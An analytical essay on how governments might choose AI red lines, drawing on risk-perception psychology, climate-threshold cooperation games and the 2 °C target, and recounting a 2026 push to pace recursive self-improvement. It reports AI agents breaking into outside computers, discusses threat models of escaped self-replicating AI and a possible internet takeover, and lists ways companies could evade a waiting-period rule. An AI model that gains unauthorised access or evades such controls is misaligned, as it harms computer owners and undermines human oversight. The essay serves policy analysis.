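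Slovic also noticed that an accident can matter far more as a signal of risk than for the damage it does. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed no one, yet it was enormously costly for the industry because people took it as evidence that nobody fully understood the technology. The Hugging Face break-in seems to have had a similar effect, since it drew a strong reaction even though the known damage was modest.

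News coverage adds to the effect. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) argued in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that risks experts consider minor often cause strong public concern because people respond only partly to the hazard itself. Psychological, social and cultural processes can strengthen or weaken their response. The headlines about Anthropic's experiment with household devices are a recent example. It is much harder to write a striking headline about the speed of algorithmic progress.

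### When a story seems likelier than its own ending

In July 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. Every future that contains both events also contains the suspension, so the longer story cannot be more likely. In symbols, for any events A and B:

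P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

The forecasters who read the longer story nevertheless gave a probability more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman, who published the results in 1983, found the same pattern with other events and with 245 students. The percentages are geometric means, a kind of average that suits estimates spread over a very wide range.

| Who judged | Broad event | Estimate | More detailed event | Estimate |
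|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | The same, with an invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | The same, with a dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | A California earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 | 3.1% |

Their explanation was that a plausible cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. People naturally judge how likely a flood is *if* there is an earthquake, and that higher figure influences their estimate of the chance that both happen.

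This applies fairly directly to AI. "People lose control of an AI system" is a broad event that includes the narrower "an AI copies itself onto rented servers, hides there, and people lose control of it", but only the narrower one has a cause, a place and a sequence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the real probability of losing control is 5%, made up of 1% for an escaped copy, 2% for a model that sabotages its developer from the inside and 2% for everything else. An official who hears only the escape story might put the probability of an escape at 3%, while a colleague asked about loss of control in general might say 2%. Someone comparing the two estimates might conclude that a red line on escape would address the whole risk, when it would address only a fifth of it.

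The oldest objection to such experiments is that people misread the question. Someone who sees both statements may take "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay popular among people who write about AI risk, points out that this misreading cannot explain the Istanbul result, because each group of forecasters saw only one statement.

But using separate groups creates a different problem. Forecasters who read about Poland had been reminded of a way that relations could collapse, so it might be reasonable for them to give a higher probability than people who had not thought of it. On that reading, the error was the other group's failure to imagine that route. This defends the forecasters better than it defends the way governments choose red lines, because a minister who forgets most of the routes to a disaster will still underestimate its probability.

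The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that the error depends on asking about probabilities. He argued that many such biases disappear when people are asked about frequencies instead, as Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman's own data partly support him. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second, which is impossible. When students were asked how many of 100 men fit each description, only 25% made the mistake. Asking first what share of the men were over 55 also reduced the errors, to 31%. Kahneman later ran experiments with Ralph Hertwig, who had worked with Gigerenzer, and they found that the effect weakened under some wordings and persisted under others. Collins sympathizes with Gigerenzer's approach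 but not with his wish to discredit the original findings.

This suggests an easy precaution. People briefing officials on AI could ask them to estimate how likely the whole class of dangers is, and then each route within it, before telling them a story about one route. Frequencies would be harder to use, because 100 versions of the next decade are much harder to picture than 100 men in a survey.

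### Paying more for less insurance

People make the same mistake when they price insurance. In *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) found that people said they would pay more for flight insurance that covered death from "terrorist acts" than for flight insurance that covered death from all possible causes, although the second policy also covers terrorist acts.

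George Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Risk as Feelings* (2001), attribute this to fear. A terrorist attack is easy to imagine, they argue, and the image produces an emotion that the phrase "all possible causes" does not. But people also offered more for hospital insurance that covered "any disease or accident" than for insurance that covered hospitalization "for any reason", and few people would find the first phrase frightening. Apparently, naming some causes is enough to make people willing to pay more, because they then think of cases they would otherwise have missed.

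If fear alone drove people's judgments of risk, a red line against an AI escaping would always have an advantage over one against research acceleration. If naming specific causes also affects those judgments, advocates could describe research acceleration through outcomes that people recognise, such as a pathogen-design model that arrives three years early or a company whose security is two generations behind its own systems. Whether this would work for AI is an open question.

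The choices in the 1993 experiments were all hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money. The paper also includes examples from real insurance markets that suggest otherwise, and the September 2001 attacks led to a much larger one. Before the attacks, American insurers covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at almost no extra charge, because those policies covered every cause they did not exclude by name. The attacks cost insurers and the companies that insure them about $40 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism from many policies, and businesses that wanted cover had to buy policies that specifically named it, at very high prices, if they could get them at all.

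Kunreuther and Pauly (2012), in *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance*, describe two ways to explain the change. In the standard economic model, insurers had always allowed for a huge loss from some unknown cause, and they raised the price when they learned more. In the behavioural model, people ignore any danger whose probability seems to fall below some threshold of concern. They treat the probability as zero, so they charge nothing for the danger and set no money aside. Once it has happened and has a name, it suddenly looks uninsurable.

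The insurers' earlier behaviour fits the behavioural model better. The 1993 World Trade Center bombing killed six people and caused $725 million of insured damage, yet the industry still did not treat terrorism as a credible threat in the United States. Some of the later price rise was surely reasonable, since the attacks had shown how large a loss could be. But for years these professionals, with a great deal of money at stake, had given almost no weight to a danger hidden inside a general category. A government could likewise treat research acceleration as one of many things its general AI policy presumably covers, until an event forces it to pay attention.

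### The case for vividness

Vividness can still be useful. People who fully understand a danger may do nothing about it, and *Risk as Feelings* collects evidence that emotion provides the missing motivation.

In one experiment, players drew cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card and two paid $50, but the $100 decks also contained occasional losses so large that anyone who kept drawing from them would lose money overall. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in planning, fully understood the game and wanted to win. But after a loss they returned to the $100 decks sooner than other players did, and they often went bankrupt. Healthy players showed signs of stress in their skin just before they drew from a $100 deck, but the patients didn't. The patients seem to have known about the risk without feeling it. Loewenstein and colleagues caution that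 the brain damage may have had other effects, and that the patients' lack of fear would have helped them in a game where the risky decks paid more overall.

Flood insurance is hard to sell even when the government subsidises it heavily, but people who have been in a flood or know someone who has are much more likely to buy it. This remains true after researchers account for how likely people think another flood is, so experience must do more than correct their estimates. Warnings that involve people and anecdotes also work better than warnings that rely on statistics.

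On this view, a red line against escaping AI could be worth having even if most of the danger comes from other sources, because it gets a government to create the inspectorate, reporting rules and legal powers it would need to deal with them. An easily recognised line may also help rival countries cooperate, a question researchers have studied with climate targets.

In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) describes how people react to an outcome that arouses strong emotion. They focus on how bad it is and too little on how likely it is, so their concern barely changes even when the probability changes a great deal. A campaign built on a frightening story about an AI escaping may therefore win support for a rule but leave the public unable to tell a serious warning from a trivial one.

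Concern prompted by a vivid event also fades. Sunstein notes that purchases of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then decline steadily as memories recede. Advocates who wait for an incident to start drafting a law may finish after most of the interest has gone. Those with a proposal on research acceleration ready in July 2026 could at least have shown it to officials who were already worried about something else.

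### Do frightening messages about AI work?

Critics have long complained that debate about extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. Throughout the experiments, participants were more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

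Campaigners for a red line can therefore probably talk about catastrophe without weakening support for rules on present harms. But people's reactions to a headline in a survey may not last. The experiments also did not compare different catastrophic scenarios, so they don't show whether a headline about an escaped AI would affect people more than one about automated research.

Opinion polls mostly ask about speed and regulation in general. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. In a survey the same year by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, 64% thought developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait until it is proven safe. Such broad agreement is politically useful, but it reveals little about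 where people would put a red line. People may want slower development because of job losses, deepfakes or a general distrust of technology companies, and a poll that offers only "slower" or "faster" cannot separate these reasons from a fear of recursive self-improvement.

### What experts want from a threshold

The most detailed evidence on thresholds themselves comes from specialists. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts in autumn 2024 to respond to 98 statements. The 166 who took part came from universities, governments, companies and civil society. The researchers scored each answer from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

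| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Training compute should not by itself decide that a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need closer examination | 0.68 |
| Capability thresholds should show when a system needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
| Capability thresholds should help decide whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| Red lines should help decide whether to pause development | 0.93 |
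| Red lines should help decide whether to withdraw or shut down a system | 1.07 |

The experts were much more willing to stop development over a red line than over a capability threshold, partly because the survey described red lines as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever safeguards exist. Anyone who accepted that description had already partly agreed to a pause. The survey did not include the harder question of which capabilities belong in that category.

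Respondents to the survey disagreed most about whether some thresholds should be based on training compute. Those from private companies leaned slightly against using compute to select systems for scrutiny (an average of −0.17), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.79). Only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so the exact gap is uncertain, but companies have an obvious reason to dislike a threshold that is hard to dispute.

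Of all 98 statements, the experts agreed most that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold (1.56). They cared less about ease of communication, which came seventh in the survey's chart of eight desirable qualities, ahead only of being expressed in numbers. The chart appears to run in order of agreement. Campaigners who choose lines that a minister can picture are therefore giving priority to something that specialists rank fairly low. The specialists may be underrating it, since they already understand the danger and do not need it made vivid.

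Schuett and colleagues also analysed a public consultation with 45 participants on the OECD's AI policy site. Twenty-five participants called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 said that regulators should combine it with other thresholds. Three thought compute was sufficient alone, and four strongly opposed using it. Nineteen favoured capability thresholds. Three named self-replication as a red line, and five suggested thresholds based on economic impact, especially the value that AI adds by automating research and development.

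Participants raised both of the contested lines without prompting, but the numbers are far too small to rank them. Anyone could take part, but the participants do not represent the general public. Together they recommended 79 publications and other resources on the subject, 37 of them academic papers, which suggests they knew more about it than most people do.

### Untested on the people who would decide

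None of these studies tested whether policymakers would choose a vivid red line over a diffuse one. Sunstein maintains that officials, like other people, judge risks by what comes easily to mind, but he cites other legal scholars for this rather than an experiment. About a quarter of the respondents to the thresholds survey worked in the public sector, but the published comparison of sectors separates only private companies from everyone else. The closest evidence comes from professionals in other fields, the forecasters in Istanbul and the insurers before 2001, and neither group was immune to errors of this kind. Officials do have advantages that someone filling in a questionnaire lacks, such as expert advisers and months to think.

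Researchers could narrow the gap with a fairly simple experiment. They could randomly divide a few hundred legislators and civil servants into three groups. One group would read about an AI catastrophe of any kind, the second about one that begins with an escaped copy of an AI, and the third about one that begins with automated research. Each group would be asked how likely an AI catastrophe is within ten years and whether they would support halting development to prevent it. If only the escape story produced a higher estimate than the general description, self-replication would have a built-in advantage that advocates of other red lines would struggle to overcome. If the automated research story also produced a higher estimate, the problem with that red line would be that few people have yet told the story well.

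## The 2 °C climate target: what a simple threshold does for cooperation

Even an official who is unmoved by vivid stories has a reason to prefer a simple red line. A government that limits its own AI companies wants to know that its rivals are limiting theirs, and governments that distrust each other can only keep to a limit that all of them can see. If so, a legible red line may be necessary for any agreement, as well as useful for winning public support. Climate policy is a test of this, since governments have spent decades trying to cooperate around one simple number.

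### No gas or some gas

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked how people coordinate when they cannot talk. If a couple lose each other in a department store, each has to guess where the other will go, knowing that the other is making the same guess. They have a good chance of meeting if the store has one obvious place to try, such as the lost-and-found desk. Schelling called such a place a focal point, an option that stands out so clearly that each person expects the other to choose it. When he asked 42 people to match a partner by naming heads or tails, 36 said heads.

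An option also has to be unique. On one of Schelling's maps, with a single house and many crossroads, the 11 people who headed for the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads all picked different ones.

Schelling used the same idea to explain why armies did not use poison gas in the Second World War, although their understanding was largely unspoken. A rule allowing "some gas" would have left open how much, where and against whom. Some such rules might have been fairer or made more military sense, but each side would have had to guess which one the other had in mind, whereas "no gas" needed no interpretation. Similarly, in Korea it was easier to use no nuclear weapons than to settle on a maximum size. He concluded that unspoken agreements need terms that differ from the alternatives in kind, because differences of degree give the two sides no obvious place to stop.

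A ban on self-replicating AI resembles "no gas", although disputes over what counts as replication make it less clear than it seems. A limit on the speed of AI research is closer to "some gas", because the leading companies already use AI in their research and governments would have to agree on how much is too much. Schelling was also mainly describing opponents who could barely communicate. He expected focal points to have less force, though still some, when people can talk, and negotiators can write definitions and annexes.

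### Paying to avoid a shared disaster

Economists have tested how thresholds affect cooperation by having students play games for real money. In the original game, by Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008), six players each received €40 and had ten rounds to put a total of €120 into a common fund. If they fell short, they risked losing whatever they had kept. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated part of the experiment, reports that most of Milinski's groups failed and only about half succeeded even with a 90% risk of loss.

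Some of those failures made financial sense. A player who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded. A player who paid nothing in a group that failed would keep, on average, €36 if the risk was 10%, €20 if it was 50%, and €4 if it was 90%. Players facing a 90% risk therefore had a strong financial reason to cooperate, but they had no way to discuss a plan.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) ran an experiment with 40 groups of ten students. Each player had €11 to buy chips for a common pot, with ten available at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid 5 cents to every player. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15, partly out of a separate €20 that could not be spent on chips. Before buying chips, players proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution. Neither was binding,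 and everyone then decided at the same time how much to contribute.

When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. In each of the other two, one player contributed far less than promised. All ten groups succeeded when only the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. Groups did far worse when the threshold itself could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. They proposed 166 chips on average, pledged about 158 and contributed 77. Nine of the ten groups were certain to fail, and the tenth had a 7% chance of avoiding the loss.

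### Why holding back pays

The players' earnings explain the collapse. The table shows what one player can expect to take home, including the separate €20, when the other nine each pay their share of a total that would guarantee safety. The last row shows what each player can expect if no one pays their share.

| Threshold | The other nine each give | You give | Chance of disaster | You can expect |
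|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 15 | 15 | 0% | €32.50 |
| 150 | 15 | 10 | 100% | €22.25 |
| 100 to 200 | 20 | 20 | 0% | €30.00 |
| 100 to 200 | 20 | 10 | 10% | €38.00 |
| 100 to 200 | 10 | 10 | 100% | €20.00 |

With a known threshold, a player who skips the five expensive chips saves €5 but causes a €15 loss. With the uncertain threshold, skipping ten expensive chips saves €10 and adds only a 10% risk of losing €15, which costs €1.50 on average. The smaller pot costs the player another 50 cents, leaving a net gain of €8. Every player has the same incentive, but if all of them skip their expensive chips, each ends up €10 worse off than if everyone had paid.

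How narrow does the range have to be before cheating stops paying? Withholding one expensive chip saves €1. It costs the player 5 cents from the smaller pot, plus €15 times the added risk, which is one divided by the width of the range. Holding back therefore does not pay if:

0.05 + 15 ÷ width ≥ 1, so width ≤ 15 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with ranges on both sides of the dividing line, again with ten groups per range.

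| Threshold | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | None | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of escaping. Widening the range slightly, to 140–160, made every group fail. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly and may come from the same groups, so they are not independent confirmation.

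### Longer games give a milder result

Countries negotiate repeatedly and can see what others do, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's players decided only once. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, used the ten-round game again, with 40 groups of six and $40 per player. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had, on average, a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. Groups told only that it lay between zero and $240 had a 42% chance. An earlier study with the same two set-ups found chances of 100% and about 42%.

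So uncertainty did harm in the longer game too, but much less. The 42% is also better than it looks, because complete safety cost too much, since players would have had to pay in every dollar they had. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that a group would maximise its expected earnings by paying in about $107, which gives a 44% chance of success. The groups paid in $101 on average, so they cooperated nearly as well as they could have.

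Halfway through, some groups learned that the threshold lay between $108 and $132. They then paid more, and their chance of avoiding disaster averaged 61%, although with so few groups the improvement in their chances could be luck. Giving groups a wider range, $84 to $156, did not help.

Like precision, communication can affect cooperation. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could share how they felt and what they expected, though determined free riders ignored these messages.

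### Where the 2 °C target came from

The economist William Nordhaus suggested the 2 °C figure almost in passing in the 1970s. He reasoned that warming of more than two or three degrees would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years, but admitted that this way of setting a standard was "deeply unsatisfactory". *Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) reports that he later forgot having suggested it. His later cost-benefit analysis favoured about 3.5 °C.

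In a 1990 report, an international advisory group proposed 2 °C as an upper limit on warming. The group also warned that anything above 1 °C might cause rapid and unpredictable damage to ecosystems (Carbon Brief, *Two degrees*, 2014), but policymakers took up the higher figure.

In 1995, the German government's advisers put the highest global average temperature of the last warm period between ice ages at 16.1 °C and allowed another half a degree, for a limit of 16.6 °C. The average at the time was 15.3 °C, which left 1.3 degrees of further warming. Adding the 0.7 degrees of warming that had already occurred gives the 2 °C target. The half-degree allowance was a judgement, and allowing a full degree would have produced a target of 2.5 °C.

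European environment ministers adopted the target in 1996. American diplomats reportedly had it removed from a draft statement for the 2008 summit of the G8, a group of large economies. A year later, the Copenhagen Accord referred to "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2 °C, and governments formally committed to that limit in Cancún in 2010. The Paris Agreement of 2015 changed it to "well below" 2 °C and called for efforts to stay within 1.5 °C.

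No scientific assessment had clearly shown 2 °C to be safe. *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues, 2015) called the target a "political consensus" about what policymakers then thought achievable and tolerable. David Victor, a professor of international relations, told National Geographic in 2014 that the target was "a combination of fantasy and irrelevance" and that it drew attention to a number with little connection to the damage people were doing.

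Jaeger and Jaeger accepted that there is no natural threshold at 2 °C but defended the target as a focal point. They compared it to the 50 km/h speed limit in many European cities. Nothing special happens at 51 km/h, and a limit of 47 might have worked as well, but drivers need one number, and a city can change it after some experience. The comparison leaves out enforcement, since a driver who ignores the limit may be fined, whereas the Copenhagen Accord relied on voluntary cuts.

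### What the target achieved

The 2 °C target worked well as a common aim. It gave ministers, scientists and campaigners one measure to argue about, and it survived the Copenhagen conference's failure to produce a binding treaty. Knutti and colleagues agreed that it was useful for anchoring discussion, but found that it had not led to the necessary emissions cuts. When their paper came out, the world was on course for 3 to 5 °C of warming by 2100, according to IIASA (2015), a research institute in Austria. Hurlstone and colleagues note that countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement still fall short of its goal.

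That resembles the games with an uncertain threshold, in which groups proposed more than they pledged and pledged more than they paid. The resemblance is suggestive, but weak climate policy has many other causes. Countries differ widely in wealth and past emissions, and their leaders answer to voters and industries, while the students all started with the same small sum of money.

Emissions might have been higher without the target, even though the goals were missed. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperated more than groups facing no threshold. We can't test whether the same was true of the 2 °C target, because we have no 30 years of climate diplomacy without it for comparison.

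Barrett and Dannenberg recommend relying less on fear of crossing the threshold and more on penalties that countries control. Their main example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade in the relevant chemicals with countries that stayed out. Once enough countries had joined, staying out cost a country more in lost trade than it saved by ignoring the rules.

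### What carries over to AI

Temperature has a large advantage over AI capability as the basis for a threshold, because many independent organisations measure it continuously and publish the results. Governments don't have to rely on oil companies to know how warm the planet is. States still bargain over what climate science means, as *The global politics of scientific consensus* describes, but they start from readings that anyone can check. For AI, the companies subject to the limit do most of the measuring and decide how much of the evidence others can see.

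An AI agreement would therefore involve two kinds of uncertainty. Nobody knows how much research acceleration is dangerous, just as nobody knows exactly where a climate tipping point lies. Governments would also be unsure how close each company was to the dangerous level. Even METR, with rare access to Anthropic's internal data, could estimate the company's acceleration only within a wide range. A government would usually know far less about a rival country's laboratories.

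The experiments do not show how much uncertainty would prevent cooperation on AI, because the dividing line depends on what is at stake. If each player had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the line would have moved from 15.8 chips to 158, and in theory even the range from 100 to 200 would have been narrow enough for cooperation. Governments might therefore cooperate around a rather vague threshold if they believed AI could kill most of their citizens, but the experiments did not test losses that large.

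The games also leave out some features of AI competition:

- **Rivalry.** The players gained nothing from getting ahead of one another. An AI company that holds back may lose customers to a competitor, and a government may fear losing a military advantage.
- **A single breach.** Warming depends on everyone's emissions added together, so one country's cheating usually adds only a little. One developer could build a catastrophically dangerous system alone, which leaves less room to free-ride on other people's restraint but makes a single cheat much more harmful.
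- **Gradual danger.** The games had a cliff edge, even when its location was hidden. The risk from faster AI research may rise as a slope, and a model by Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, shows that the shape of the risk strongly affects whether cooperation can succeed.

A clear number can also lead people to settle on the wrong target. In the 2025 experiment, the groups that received the precise warning knew that a total of $132, or $22 each, would make them completely safe. But their proposals centred on $120, the middle of the range, which left a 50% chance of disaster. Only two of the ten groups paid enough to be safe, although this would have cost each player only $2 more than an equal share of $120.

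Governments could make a similar mistake by agreeing to ban AI self-replication because it is the red line they can all describe, then treating full compliance as success while companies automate AI research.

Moving a focal point is possible but slow. One of Schelling's puzzles suggests why early proposals have an advantage. Two players had to choose the same letter without talking, after one of them had suggested R. Eight of the nine people who received that suggestion chose R, even though another letter would have paid them more. Self-replication has had a similar advantage as a red line since the Beijing statement of 2024. Climate negotiators took five years to get from the 2 °C commitment in Cancún to the stricter wording in Paris. AI is changing too quickly for such a delay, so an AI treaty would need a much faster way to revise its thresholds, such as a technical body that could tighten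 them without a new round of negotiations.

A treaty could also copy the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, perhaps by denying advanced chips to countries that refuse to join. That would give governments a reason to take part even if they disagreed about where the danger begins. Inspections would still be needed, because a country could join, receive the chips and break the rules in secret.

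## The 2026 campaign to limit recursive self-improvement

Self-replication lost its early lead as a proposed red line in 2026, when staff at the leading AI companies, a chief executive and the UN's human rights chief all called for ways to restrain recursive self-improvement. They did so although recursive self-improvement is much harder to picture than an escaped copy of an AI. Some of the proposals also included rules that were meant to be checkable by an inspector.

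### Warnings from inside the companies

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself*, published in June, that full recursive self-improvement had not happened and was not inevitable, but might come before most institutions were ready for it. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would support a pause only if several well-funded laboratories in more than one country stopped on the same terms.

In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called a pause "literally impossible" and said that Elon Musk would never slow down. The magazine noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares only days earlier. It also asked the company how such a brake would work and got no reply.

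On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. By 12 August it had 1,376 signatures, at least a quarter of them anonymous (Deseret News, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it (Willison, 2026).

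The letter's signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. This is more cautious than the summary in Deseret News, which described the request as slowing AI development until people can be sure of controlling it. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language "slightly vague". The vagueness probably helped the letter attract signatures, because people who wanted to slow down at once and people who only wanted the ability to slow down could sign the same text.

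A week later, in *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) defined the term more precisely as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. They argued that American rules would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He argued that a more capable group of agents with the same flaws could do catastrophic damage, and worried that within six to 12 months such a group might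 take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. By 2026 he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan, which did not include halting training, was to put outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinate among democratic countries, then attempt a global arrangement.

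*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all backed the idea within hours. Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented, and officials in Washington called it a hoax.

### September at the United Nations

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, went further in a document dated 14 September. According to *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), he urged countries to press companies to immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement until research had made it safe. Brakel directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, which supports the same demand.

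A week later, 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland. The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

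The leaders called only for a meeting if a threshold is crossed. They did not specify which capabilities they meant, and they did not mention self-improvement. Their call would fit a threshold for hacking or biological weapons equally well, so campaigners cannot fairly cite it as support for a limit on self-improvement.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern the technology.

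Civil-society groups were more specific. On 24 September, in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked every country to halt development of the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". AI Safety Connect, CeSIA and The Future Society issued a joint statement the same day. CeSIA's Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had argued in 2024 for a treaty against self-replicating AI, but CeSIA now put self-improvement first.

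### Why the demand changed

Amodei gave faster progress and the break-in as his reasons. The employees wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. The heads of government cited AI systems that had gained unauthorised access to real computers, as well as warnings from scientists and executives about the pace of development.

We can only infer that any of these reasons made self-improvement replace self-replication as the main demand, but the dates rule out some explanations. Anthropic published its warning about self-improvement a month before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have started the discussion. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast came out in November, too late to have influenced anyone in September. Company staff could see internal evidence of acceleration before then, but most officials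 had to take their word for it.

The break-ins are also not an obvious reason to limit recursive self-improvement, because the agents hacked other people's computers rather than designing their successors. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, a coalition cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers and asked for binding safety standards and independent audits. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), does not mention self-improvement.

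The most plausible explanation is that insiders connected the Hugging Face attack with research acceleration. Anyone who had read about the attack could imagine the same agents a few generations later, which gave people a frightening picture of research acceleration that they had lacked before. Fortune (2026) reported that the incidents had alarmed many researchers within the companies, and one at Anthropic resigned in September with a public warning. It is less clear why CeSIA reordered its priorities. It may have accepted the argument that replication was a poor guide to the largest risks, or it may have focused on what governments were paying attention to.

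### Fourteen days, or ninety

In June, Anthropic had not publicly explained how a brake would work. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law that would include a "speed limit" on self-improvement. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

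Anthropic itself adopted 14 days as an experiment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had said a few weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

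A waiting period avoids the hardest problem with research acceleration, which is measuring how fast research is going. An inspector would need to know when the model's training ended and when the model first worked on its successor. Logs of which models the researchers and their agents used would provide the second date.

The rule also has more effect as development gets faster. Suppose that each model builds the next one and that work cannot begin until the wait is over. Then:

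generations per year = 365 ÷ (days to build a generation + days of waiting)

The first two rows below use OpenAI's example of normal and fivefold speed. The last row is invented.

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 2.6 a year | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 weeks | 13.0 | 8.7 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 1 week | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A 90-day wait would bring OpenAI's fivefold speed most of the way back to normal. Even if each generation took only a week to develop, the wait would keep the number of generations below four a year. At the fivefold speed, Anthropic's 14-day wait would still allow more than three times the normal number of generations.

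These figures flatter the rule, because the previous model can go on doing research during the wait. A company could also get around it in several ways:

- **Moving the finish line.** Developers keep adjusting a model after its main training. A company could put an unfinished version to work on the successor before declaring the training complete.
- **Small steps.** Several modest upgrades might each fall short of "significantly more capable".
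- **Relabelling the work.** Safety and security work is exempt from Anthropic's wait, Parekh reports. A model that repairs a training system for safety reasons may also make the next model easier to build, so the inspector would have to judge the purpose of the work as well as its date.

Even a company that followed the rule in good faith could miss a dangerous flaw. The waiting period ends whether or not anyone has learned how the model behaves, and a model can break into outside systems during a security test on the first day. It would be safer to make the wait a minimum and also require evaluators to approve the model before it starts capabilities research, though they would then need a standard for approval.

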